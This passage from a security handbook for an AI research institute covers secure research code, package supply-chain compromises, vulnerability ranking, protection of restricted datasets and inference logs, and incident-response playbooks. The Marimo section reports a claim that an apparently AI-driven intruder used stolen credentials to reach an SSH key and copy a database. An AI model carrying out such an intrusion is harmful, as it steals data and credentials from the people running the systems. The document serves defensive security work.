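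## Writing research code securely and fixing vulnerabilities

The intake procedure checks other people's models and datasets, but an institute's own researchers write much of the code that handles its weights, often in a hurry and for a single paper. The code also depends on outside packages, some of which will turn out to have flaws. A group therefore needs a few habits for writing and releasing code securely, and a way to decide which flaws to fix first.

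### A routine that researchers will keep

Researchers may change an experiment ten times a day, so a group should require review only for code that reads or writes weights, handles credentials or restricted data, or controls how the group builds and releases software. GitHub and similar platforms can enforce this with a file that lists who must approve changes to each folder. The reviewer checks whether the change sends data anywhere new, prints a secret, loads a file in an unsafe format or gives a job more permissions.

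Release code belongs on a protected branch, a version of the code that nobody can change directly. A change is merged only after the tests pass and a second person approves it, and the approval lapses if the author edits the code afterwards. These rules have to apply to administrators too. Researchers can work on their own branches without these restrictions.

Experiments and releases also need separate environments. People can install new packages in the experimental one, so it shouldn't hold publishing credentials or the only copy of a checkpoint. A release should start from reviewed code and a recorded checkpoint, never from someone's working folder.

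A pinned dependency is an outside package fixed at one exact version, preferably with its hash. The pins go in a lock file, which should also cover those packages' own dependencies. Without a lock file, the same installation command can install different software from one day to the next. Pinning also preserves old flaws, so somebody has to update the pins, perhaps once a month.

An isolated build system assembles the software on a fresh machine and deletes the machine afterwards. Tests and scanners run a lot of outside code, so they should run in a job that has no credentials. A separate job can then publish the result with a temporary token.

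Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extend NIST's general guidance on secure development to AI. Their document, NIST SP 800-218A, lists 48 tasks and gives 21 of them high priority, which is too many for a small group. Five matter most:

- Separate the environments.
- Restrict access to weights and settings.
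- Check outside components before using them.
- Review or scan the code.
- Watch for newly reported flaws in machine-learning libraries.

The document mentions safe model formats only under a low-priority task. A laboratory that opens strangers' models every week should rank them higher.

Booth and colleagues treat code written by people and by AI alike, because all of it needs checking. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can speed up the release of vulnerable software. A researcher with a coding agent can produce more code in a day than a colleague can read, which is another reason to keep the part that needs review small.

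### Malicious releases of LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

LiteLLM is a Python package for calling models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions were available on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build system. The official LiteLLM container was unaffected because it pins its dependencies. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own team and an outside firm found no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions.

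Forty minutes is 2.8 percent of a day, so a project that installs the newest version once a day, at a random time, would probably have avoided the attack. If it ran 50 automated builds at random times that day, the chance that at least one installed a malicious version would be 1 − 0.972⁵⁰, or about 76 percent.

PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for organising training code, was similarly compromised on 30 April. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the compromise to a takeover of the publisher's account, and reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 collected developers' credentials and published further infected packages. The makers' advisory in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) also describes code that appears to harvest credentials. Going back to version 2.6.1 removes the code,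 but anyone who installed the later versions also has to replace every credential that was on the machine.

In both cases the newest version was the dangerous one. The institute's package mirror could therefore hold back new versions for seven days, which would have been long enough to avoid both. Fixes for serious flaws can't wait that long, so someone should read the advisory and put the new version through the intake checks the same day.

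### From inventory to verification

Vulnerability management means finding known flaws in the software an organisation uses and dealing with them in a sensible order. It has five steps:

1. **Inventory.** List each program and its version on every machine and inside every container. Lock files supply much of this automatically. Notebook servers that researchers started themselves are the most likely to be missing.
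2. **Discovery.** Compare the list with vulnerability databases every day, and subscribe to the security notices of the main tools. Databases can be slow, as with the flaw in the Transformers library.
3. **Ranking.** Decide which flaws need action today and which can wait.
4. **Repair or workaround.** Install the fix, or remove the danger another way, for example by switching off the faulty feature or blocking access to it.
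5. **Verification.** Check the version that is actually running. A program keeps its old code in memory until it restarts, and a container has its own copies of libraries, so updating the machine underneath doesn't change them.

Verification also includes looking for intruders who got in before the fix, because "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," according to a CISA statement quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026).

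### Ranking four flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need beforehand and how much damage they can do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone anywhere will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited.

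None of these accounts for where an organisation runs the software. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that binds US civilian agencies, combines KEV status with three other factors: whether the machine is open to the internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or partial control. For every numbered flaw, CISA publishes all of this information except exposure, which each organisation has to work out for itself.

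Suppose the institute learns of four flaws on the same morning. Their scores are invented, and their deadlines come from the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Open to internet | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror: anyone who can connect can take it over | 9.8 | 3% | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
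| GPU driver: a logged-in user can become administrator | 8.8 | 0.1% | No | No | No | Total | Next system upgrade |
| Notebook server: runs a stranger's commands after repeated attempts | 8.1 | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Public demonstration: reveals some of the server's files | 7.5 | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |

If the institute ranked the flaws by severity alone, it would fix the mirror and the driver first, even though attackers were already using the other two flaws against machines they could reach. Taking a machine off the internet often allows more time to fix it. Under CISA's rules, the institute would then have 14 days to fix the demonstration but still only three to fix the notebook server, because the server's flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker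 total control.

The institute should change this order where its situation differs from a government office's. Many people, including outside collaborators, can log in to a research cluster, and any of them could exploit the driver flaw. If those machines hold the patient model, the institute should fix the flaw before the next upgrade. It should also fix the mirror in less than 60 days, because whoever controls the mirror can alter the software that restricted jobs install. The July 2026 intrusion involved flaws in package proxies, which do a similar job.

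### The Marimo intrusion

Marimo is an open-source notebook, a program for writing and running Python in a web browser. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed that anyone who could reach a Marimo server could open a command line on it without logging in. The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026).

Sysdig, a security company, saw the attack because it had set up vulnerable servers as decoys within hours of the disclosure. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the faulty address and explained the flaw. The intruder tested the flaw with a short script, then returned and, in under three minutes, read a settings file containing fake cloud credentials and searched for SSH keys. Sysdig also saw probes from another 125 IP addresses, none of which led to a break-in.

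Sysdig infers from how fast the intruder acted that attackers use AI to turn advisories into attacks. That is plausible, but its records don't show it, and Sysdig itself reports that the intruder explored the server by hand and even mistyped a command. Sysdig also observed only a single attacker on decoys, so its data can't establish how many real Marimo users lost data. Still, the case shows that even a tool with few users can be attacked quickly.

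The attacker acted before the flaw appeared on the lists of known flaws. Sysdig noted that it had no CVE number at the time of its report, and CISA added it to KEV only on 23 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026). Under the rules CISA adopted in June, an exposed Marimo server would have had a three-day deadline from the start, which would still have been too long. The only reliable protection was to keep the server off the public internet, or behind a separate login, before anyone knew about the flaw.

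A later attack on Marimo went further. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) retells a Sysdig report that an intruder broke in on 10 May, used credentials from the server to get an SSH key, and copied an internal database. Zero Hunt says this took less than an hour, but the times it lists add up to 69 minutes. The commands built on the output of earlier ones, which suggests an AI agent was choosing them. Zero Hunt, which sells defences against such attacks, calls it a production breach, but Sysdig's April evidence came from decoys, and the May evidence may have too.

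### How AI changes repair deadlines

A developer can use AI to find flaws before releasing software, and then users never have to patch them. Once the software is in use, attackers have an advantage because they need only one working attack on one unpatched machine, while defenders have to test and install a fix everywhere. Finding more flaws also means more fixes to install. CISA (2026) cited the shrinking time between a fix and an attack as a reason for its new directive. Its acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, said that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to fix systems open to automated mass attack, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*.

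Most organisations take weeks to fix known security flaws. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, with a median time to fix of 43 days.

Stricter deadlines may not help if they cover too much. In *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*, Smith (2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run vulnerability response at CISA, said agencies had done better with slightly longer deadlines because very short ones can overwhelm IT teams. CISA's directive partly addresses this problem by letting most flaws wait. In a trial at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws had a three-day deadline, and over 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. An institute with many public demonstrations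 might have a larger share of urgent flaws, but it can reduce that share by taking down old demonstrations.

Federal agencies have to meet the new deadlines from early December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires matching rules by 7 December. An institute that rents machines should ask which software its provider patches, because the institute usually has to patch the rest.

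The institute should aim to act within hours when a stranger could take over an exposed system without logging in. Someone must have the authority to disconnect the system the same evening, even if the fix has to wait until morning.

### Patching during a training run

Researchers dislike stopping a run that has been going for weeks, and may postpone updates until it ends. Stopping often loses less computing time than they expect. Suppose the institute is training its next open model for 30 days on 64 GPUs, with a checkpoint every two hours, when the driver flaw appears. Stopping straight after a checkpoint loses almost no work, compared with an average of one hour's work at a random moment. If updating, testing and restarting take three hours, the institute loses 64 × 3 = 192 GPU-hours, or 0.4 percent of the run's 46,080.

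A new driver may also slow the run or slightly change its results. The team can update one spare machine, resume a small test job on it from a checkpoint, and compare the speed and training error with the same test on the old driver. If the results match closely, the team updates the other machines at the next convenient checkpoint and records the training step at which the driver version changed.

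Until then, the team can reduce the risk by isolating the training machines. An attacker has to run code on a machine to exploit the driver flaw, so the team can reserve the machines for this one job and block all other logins. Isolation works less well against a flaw in the training program itself, especially if the program reads new data from outside during the run.

If the run can't stop, for example because the institute's time on a shared cluster is about to end, the person who accepts risk can sign a short exception. It should name the flaw, the machines, the temporary protections, the person watching the logs and the repair date. The exception should end early if the flaw enters KEV or someone publishes a working attack. Changing the repair date should require a new signature.

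The exception must not cover signs of an actual intrusion. If the team finds such signs, it stops the run, because an intruder may have altered the weights as well as copied them. It then needs a checkpoint from before the intrusion. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version, and weighing the time and expense of rebuilding the model.

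### Testing the routine

The institute can check these arrangements in an afternoon:

1. Try to change the protected branch directly from an administrator's account. The platform should refuse.
2. Give the build system a package whose hash differs from the one in the lock file. The build should stop.
3. List the credentials available to the job that runs tests and scanners. There should be none.
4. Choose a flaw that someone marked as fixed last month, and look up the version in the running program.
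5. Pick a common library and time how long it takes to list every machine and container that uses it, including notebook servers that researchers set up themselves.

If the last test takes more than ten hours, the institute would not have finished finding its Marimo servers before the first attack.

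## Protecting restricted datasets and inference records

A leaked dataset or inference record mostly harms the people it describes, whereas the theft of an institute's own model mostly harms the institute. People can't change a diagnosis or a genome as they could a password. The institute often holds this information under a contract, a consent form or a law, so its director can't decide alone to accept the risk of a leak. For example, if a server holding a hospital's records has a known weakness, the hospital should have a say in whether work continues.

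### Three kinds of dataset

Openly licensed data, such as a collection of encyclopedia articles, does not need to be kept secret. The institute should save the licence with the data, because the terms may require credit or forbid some uses, and the publisher may change them later. The intake checks and hashes protect the data's integrity. Open data can still contain personal details. If a public collection of forum posts includes names and illnesses, the institute should remove those details or treat the collection as personal data.

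Personal data describes identifiable people. The most sensitive collections are often controlled-access, which means a researcher has to apply and a committee decides whether to approve the project. A data-use agreement then sets the terms, and the project lead should enforce as many of them as possible through system settings. The list of approved users becomes an access group, the end date becomes an expiry date for access, and a ban on sharing the data becomes a short list of approved destinations. No setting can enforce a ban on trying to identify participants, so everyone on the project should read the agreement.

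The last kind is data that could cause harm, or lose its value, if the wrong people or models saw it. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers called in the journal *Science* for access rules on a narrow band of new pathogen data, with most biological data left open, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Some developers leave virus data out of their models' training, but anyone who can download the data can add it by fine-tuning. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, said that there is no expert-backed framework for identifying dangerous datasets. A laboratory therefore has to judge for itself, preferably with an outside biosecurity expert. It should keep such data on isolated machines, approve each user by name, and protect any model trained on the data just as strictly.

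Held-out evaluation data is a set of test questions that a model must not be trained on. Only the evaluation job and the few people who maintain the test should be able to read the answers. Many test makers also put a canary, a long random string, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string, and a model that can complete it was probably trained on the file. Failure to complete the string doesn't rule out training on the questions, because someone may have copied them without the canary.

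When an institute tests a model that another company runs, that company receives the test questions and may keep them in its logs. The contract should forbid the company from training on them. The institute can also write two sets of questions of equal difficulty and use one only on models it runs itself. If a later model does much better on the set that was sent out than on the private set, the questions sent out have probably leaked.

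### The NIH rules for genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports more than 40 controlled-access repositories. Since 25 January 2025, researchers who gain or renew access to human genomic data in some of them have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, according to Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. Jacobs (2026) explains in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* that the requirement now covers users of all these repositories.

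NIH (2024) requires users to attest that their institution and any cloud service they use comply. Researchers outside the United States who can't meet the NIST standard may use ISO 27001 and ISO 27002 instead. University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that NIH accepts a self-assessment or a plan to fix the gaps, and that the rule applies to the systems that hold the data, not the whole institution. NIH doesn't plan active audits, so compliance depends largely on the institution's honesty.

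An institute can easily work from outdated requirements. NIH's document cites Revision 3 of the NIST standard, but WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) describes 110 controls in 14 families, the count in Revision 2. An institute should ask the repository which revision it expects. NIH (2025) originally set the deadlines for repositories for November 2025 and February 2026, but Jacobs gives 27 January and 1 April 2026, with transparency rules to follow in the autumn.

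A broader draft policy from NIH (2025) would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including health records and images of the face or head. It was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. A repository that only requires users to register would not count as controlled-access under the draft, so a gated Hugging Face repository with automatic approval would not qualify.

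NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) contains standard terms that are a useful model for other data-use agreements:

- Users may not try to identify or contact participants.
- Only people on the approved request may have the data, and outside collaborators need approval through their own institution.
- Approval lasts at most 12 months. The applicant must be a permanent senior employee, not a student or postdoc.
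- The institution reports a breach within 24 hours of identifying it, and sends a detailed report within three business days of that notice.
- At the end of the project, the institution destroys every copy, except what the law requires it to keep.

The 24-hour limit also applies at weekends, so the institute needs the repository's contact details and a deputy who can send the report.

NIH's data security rules have slowed some research. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a group at the University of Louisville that lost access to a child development study for two months because it had no compliant servers, even though the group didn't plan to use the genomic data. A small institute may do better to analyse the data on an NIH-supported cloud platform than to build its own compliant system.

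A federal audit of All of Us, NIH's own large health and genetics programme, led to recommendations to enforce access controls better and to stop users from downloading individual participants' data, according to FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026). Server security does little to protect records once an approved user has copied them to a laptop.

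### Models trained on controlled data

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data, including its weights, as a derivative of that data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project closes. They may not paste controlled data into a public AI tool.

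NIH describes its limits on sharing and keeping models trained on controlled genomic data as a temporary pause while it works out how researchers can do both safely. Until it issues new guidance, a laboratory that wants to publish its model should not train it on this data. If a researcher fine-tunes the institute's next open model on controlled genomes as an experiment, that version can't go into the public release. The institute should train it in a separate folder and list every checkpoint and adapter that comes from it, so that it can delete them all when the project ends.

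### What a log entry contains, and the DeepSeek exposure

Besides the prompt and output, an inference record typically includes the time, the user's account and network address, the model version, any attached files and the result of any safety filter. Researchers want the text so they can see where the model fails. Safety reviewers want suspicious conversations and a way to link those from the same user. Security staff mostly want to know who connected, when, and how much data they took, while courts may want any records the organisation has kept.

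In January 2025 Wiz took only minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats, API keys and details of internal systems in plain text. Visitors could run any query from a web browser and had full control of the database. The number of people affected is unknown, since one conversation can produce many log entries.

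Wiz had no security contact at DeepSeek, so it wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It got no reply, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. In BusinessWorld's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*, Wiz's technology chief says it took less than an hour. The database may have been open for much longer, though, and Wiz thought others had probably found it too.

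A password would have stopped casual visitors. Removing the API keys before they reached the log would have limited the damage even without one.

### Collecting, redacting and deleting records

Suppose the institute's public demonstration of a medical model handles 2,000 conversations a day. It could protect the records in six steps:

1. **Collect less.** If the institute keeps every conversation for a year, a leak exposes 730,000 of them. If it keeps a random 5 percent for 30 days, a leak exposes 3,000.
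2. **Remove secrets and identifiers.** A program searches each entry for credentials, names, dates of birth and addresses before anything reaches the disk. It replaces the account name with a pseudonym.
3. **Encrypt.** Each week's records get their own key, which the institute destroys when those records are due for deletion.
4. **Restrict reading.** Researchers see only the redacted sample, and two safety reviewers can open flagged conversations.
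5. **Log who reads.** The system records the reader, the reason and the number of entries. If a reviewer who normally opens 20 a day opens 500, somebody asks why.
6. **Delete on schedule.** A program deletes old records automatically, including copies in debugging tools and shared folders.

The pseudonym in step 2 should come from a keyed hash, which combines the account name with a secret key. An ordinary hash is too easy to reverse. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find a match. An investigator who suspects a particular account can ask the key holder to compute its pseudonym, then search for that pseudonym.

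Redaction will miss some identifying details. A prompt from "a 43-year-old lighthouse keeper with a rare blood disorder" contains no name, but a neighbour would know who wrote it. Redacted records therefore still need access limits and a deletion date.

Deleting all records quickly would protect users best, but it would also destroy evidence of undetected intrusions. To balance the two, the institute can keep text for a short time and connection data for much longer.

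| Record | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted 5 percent sample of conversations | Researchers on the project | 30 days |
| Conversations flagged by the safety filter | Two safety reviewers | 6 months, or until the case closes |
| Connection data: time, pseudonym, network address, model version, bytes sent | Security staff | 12 months in a searchable store, then 18 in an archive |
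| Log of who read the other records | Someone outside the project | 30 months |
| Anything relevant to an open incident or lawsuit | The investigator or lawyer in charge | Until that person releases it in writing |

The 12- and 18-month retention periods come from a US federal rule that NIH's guidebook applies to its repositories. Other institutes don't have to follow it, but a total of 30 months is not excessive, given that Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Connection data can show that an account downloaded 4 GB at 3 a.m. without revealing what any patient asked. It is still often personal data, and a lawyer should check the retention periods against local law.

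Under this schedule, the institute will probably have no copy of an attacker's prompt if the filter doesn't flag it. This is acceptable for a public demonstration that can't reach internal systems. For an AI agent that can change code or open files, the institute should keep full records for longer. These records will mostly describe staff work, and an investigator would need them.

To test the arrangement, someone types a fake patient's details and a fake API key into the demonstration, with sampling temporarily set to 100 percent, then searches the logs, error reports and backups for both. After 30 days they search again for the rest of the conversation. Someone should also scan the institute's addresses from outside for open databases, as Wiz did with DeepSeek's.

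### When a court stops deletion

On 13 May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked for this because the logs might show users copying their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it.

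The two sides later reached a deal, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already set aside. The exception was data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI also had to keep saving the outputs of certain accounts.

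The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In March 2026 the same judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

An institute can't prevent such an order, but it can limit the effect. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), advice from the law firm Duane Morris, recommends systems that can pause deletion for one product, region or group of users. Without that option, a dispute over one demonstration could stop deletion everywhere. The firm also recommends recording how much data the pause affects and what it costs, so that the institute has evidence for ending it later. The saved records should go into a separate store that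 researchers can't open. The institute also needs to be able to pause deletion after an intrusion, and should test this in advance.

A US Certificate of Confidentiality forbids its holder to disclose research participants' identifiable, sensitive information in court proceedings without their consent. Ordinary chat logs have no such protection, so an institute is safest if it either never creates them or deletes them on a routine schedule before any dispute arises.

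### Why deletion doesn't reach the model

A dataset stores each record in its own place, but a model doesn't. In simplified form, each step of training changes the weights *w* like this:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η *g*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the batch of records used at step *t*, *g* is the direction that would increase the model's error on that batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a patient's record appears at step 1,000 of 10,000. Reversing the change made at that step would not remove the record's influence, because the training program calculated the next 9,000 changes from weights the record had already altered. The only certain remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before step 1,000 and repeat the rest without the record. Programs often go through the data several times in random order, so this can mean repeating almost the whole run.

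A model usually can't reproduce every record it was trained on, but it is more likely to memorise text that is unusual or appears many times. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove a record's influence without full retraining. It is hard to confirm that they have worked, because someone with a better method might still extract a record that a tester could not.

The institute can make deletion easier by planning for it. It could train a separate adapter for each data supplier and delete that adapter when the agreement ends, provided the base model was never trained on the data. It could also keep records in a database that the model searches when it answers a question. Deleting a record from the database removes it from later answers, but not from logs of earlier ones.

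The institute should promise participants only what it can do. For the hospital project, it could let patients withdraw completely until a set date before training starts. If a patient withdraws later, the institute can promise to delete their record from the dataset within 30 days and from backups within 90, and to leave the record out of future training. It can also promise to tell the patient which existing models used the record and when it will retire or retrain them. It should not promise to remove the record's influence from those models, and it can't recall copies of a model it has published. Some patients may have a legal right to more than this, so the hospital's lawyers and ethics committee should approve the wording before anyone signs a consent form.

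## Responding to a compromised repository

Access rules and outbound limits make intrusions rarer and less harmful, but some will still succeed. The institute may then have only minutes to decide whether to take a public model offline or stop a training run, and the person who notices the problem may be a postdoc working on a Saturday. The institute therefore needs to settle in advance who decides, what they may switch off and which records they will need.

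### A plan from preparation to review

The usual starting point for incident response is NIST SP 800-61, whose third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the 2012 version. The 2012 version described a cycle that a separate team completed, usually within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version spreads the work across the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

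The revision leaves out most technical instructions because they change too quickly. It recommends playbooks, which are lists of steps for particular kinds of incident, but an institute has to write its own for model repositories. The overall plan could be:

1. **Prepare.** Name the people, collect the logs, write the playbooks and practise.
2. **Detect and declare.** Compare each alarm with written criteria and decide whether it is an incident. NIST's definition includes imminent threats, so nobody has to wait for proof of harm.
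3. **Contain.** Stop the intruder from reaching anything else.
4. **Investigate.** Find out what the intruder reached, including on systems that raised no alarm.
5. **Remove and restore.** Delete what the intruder left behind, fix the weakness they used, and return to service from checked copies.
6. **Review.** Record what happened and what has to change, with an owner and a date for each change.

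Containment and investigation overlap, and the team should act on what it learns without waiting for the review. If it learns on the first day that an alarm went to someone who has left the organisation, it should fix that the same day.

### Who may stop a training run at night

| Role | Who has it at the institute | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Four engineers in turn | Revoke any credential, take a repository offline, disconnect a machine, pause a training run |
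| Incident lead | Head of IT or a deputy | Declare an incident, call in other staff, set priorities |
| Asset owner | Project lead | Decide which of the project's work resumes first |
| Director | Director or a deputy | Approve wiping a machine, hiring outside investigators or letting an intruder continue under watch |
| Legal and data protection | Lawyer and data protection officer | Report to regulators and data suppliers |
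| Communications | Press officer | Publish warnings that the incident lead has checked |

The on-call responder can act alone because the institute can undo all of these actions. Suppose she pauses the 64-GPU training run at midnight, just after a checkpoint, and the alarm turns out to be false. By eight in the morning the institute has lost 512 GPU-hours, or 1.1 percent of the run. If she waits for permission and the alarm is real, the institute may lose the model. The institute should state in the plan that nobody will be blamed for a false alarm, because otherwise people will hesitate to act.

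One person can hold several roles, but the incident lead shouldn't also type the commands, because the lead has to keep track of the time, the deadlines and the people still waiting for an answer. If the suspect is an employee, the lead also brings in human resources and keeps the response group small.

On a shared cluster, the institute can usually cancel its own jobs but can't disconnect the machines, so it needs the operator's emergency number and a written agreement on what each side may do. The responder also needs an administrator account on the public model platform, since a researcher's account may not have permission to take a repository offline.

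Everyone listed in the table should have the phone numbers on paper, because an intruder may be reading the institute's email and chat. Incident emails may also end up in spam folders, as they did at Bath.

### Logs to collect before an incident

| Log | What it can show | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Whose account the intruder used, from where | Old servers outside single sign-on |
| Token use | Every request made with a leaked token | No token ID, so all of one user's tokens look alike |
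| Downloads | Who took a model or dataset | Only a total for public repositories |
| Commits | What changed, when and under whose name | An intruder with enough rights may rewrite the history |
| Permission changes | New members, tokens, keys and public links | Kept for a few weeks, or only on a paid plan |
| Key use | Which data keys someone unwrapped | Nobody knows what a normal day looks like |
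| Outbound traffic | How much data left, and its destination | Totals only, with no record of the machine |

An intruder who takes over a machine can delete its logs, so each system should continuously send its log entries to a separate server where the system's own administrators can't edit them. All clocks should use the same time, preferably UTC. If one system's clock is an hour off, a download may appear to come before the login that made it possible.

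NIST recommends software that reduces a large number of events to a few that people can read. A small institute can get much of the benefit by sending an alarm for every rare and important action. If it changes its release repositories twice a month, phoning the on-call responder about every change takes only 24 calls a year. New administrators, new publishing tokens and changes to the outbound cap also warrant a call. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

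### Four playbooks

**A leaked token.** Here speed matters most, because the token works for anyone who has it.

1. Note the token's ID, owner and permissions. This takes a minute, and some services remove the details once the token is gone.
2. Revoke it. This comes before deleting it from the web page or code, because other people may already have copies.
3. Search the logs from the earliest time the token could have leaked, not from the time someone noticed.
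4. Look for new tokens, SSH keys, accounts and scheduled jobs. They keep working after the original token stops.
5. If the token could change repositories, check each of them using the playbook for an altered model.
6. Issue a replacement with fewer rights, and only then restart the jobs that need it.

**Suspected theft of weights.** The transfer may still be running, so the responder begins with the network.

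1. Cut the outbound connection but leave the machines on. A thief with half the files may not have a usable model, and the machines' memory may hold evidence.
2. Disable the model's master key and every account that can read the weights. This helps if the thief has copied encrypted files but not yet unwrapped their keys.
3. Compare the logs for storage, keys and outbound traffic to estimate how much the thief could have.
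4. Search the suspected account's whole history. Google's records contained Linwei Ding's earlier uploads for months before anyone looked.
5. Tell the director, the lawyer and any data supplier while the investigation continues, because their deadlines may already be running.

The estimate in step 3 needs to account for compression. If 12 GB has left the network, the institute has to assume that the thief may have a working version of the 132 GB patient model, because a copy compressed 16-fold takes up only about 8 GB.

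If an attacker has altered a model or dataset, the first aim is to stop people from using it and the second is to work out what the altered version does, because every new download can harm someone else.

1. Revoke the credential that made the change, or remove all write access if the log doesn't identify it. Otherwise the intruder may be able to undo the next steps.
2. Take the repository offline and pause internal jobs that use it.
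3. Save a private copy of the altered files and their hashes. The restoration may destroy the only evidence of what the intruder did.
4. Find the last good version by comparing hashes with a signed record stored elsewhere.
5. Restore that version and check it from outside.
6. List the models and results that depend on the altered files, and warn the people who use them. For a dataset, this includes every model trained on it since the change.

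**Exposed records.** The harm falls on the people in the records, so they and the data supplier should hear before the investigation is complete.

1. Block public access without deleting the database. Deletion would make it impossible to tell people what was exposed.
2. Save the access logs and the faulty settings, and pause the scheduled deletion of related logs.
3. Revoke any passwords or keys in the records, because a visitor could use them at once.
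4. Call the hospital or other supplier, even if the number of patients is still unknown.
5. Count the people affected, not the rows. One patient may have hundreds of log entries, and one entry may name a whole family.
6. Tell those people what was exposed and what they can do about it.

### Revoking access or watching the intruder

Revoking a credential alerts the intruder that they have been detected. If they have other ways in, they may then become more careful, delete evidence or rush to copy what is left. Watching them for a while before revoking access could reveal those other routes. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting an intruder into a sandbox to gather evidence, but advise consulting the legal department first, because delaying containment gives the intruder time to compromise other systems.

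The harm from waiting depends on how much the intruder can do. On an unrestricted connection of 100 megabits a second, each hour of waiting could let the intruder copy 45 GB. The patient project's cap of 250 MB a day would reduce that to about 10 MB an hour on average, but it would not stop the intruder from altering files or stealing more passwords.

Most institutes should revoke access immediately, since they have nobody to watch an intruder around the clock. If the intruder has clearly reached several systems, the team can instead block outbound traffic, spend an hour or two listing every account and machine involved, and then cut them all off together. Watching for longer makes sense only with outside specialists, the director's approval and a fixed time to stop.

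Revocation conflicts less with preserving evidence. The responder can usually save what matters first or at the same time:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network without switching it off, because restarting erases its memory.
2. Record the running programs and open connections, then copy the memory if someone knows how. A training machine may have a terabyte or more, so the short records come first.
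3. Copy the disk, or take a snapshot if the machine is in the cloud.
4. Compute a hash of each copy, and write down who made it, when, and who has had it since.

The log server already holds the rest. If a program is destroying files, the responder should switch the machine off, even though this erases the contents of its memory. NIST doesn't expect formal evidence handling for every incident, because most never reach a court. But nobody knows on the first day whether an incident will, so it is worth keeping a written record, which takes little effort.

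### Treating every reachable credential as stolen

Logs show when someone uses a credential but rarely when someone copies it. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can read every file on it and the memory of every running program, including those of other users. They can then keep a copied key for months before trying it. A lack of suspicious use is therefore not a good reason to leave a credential in place.

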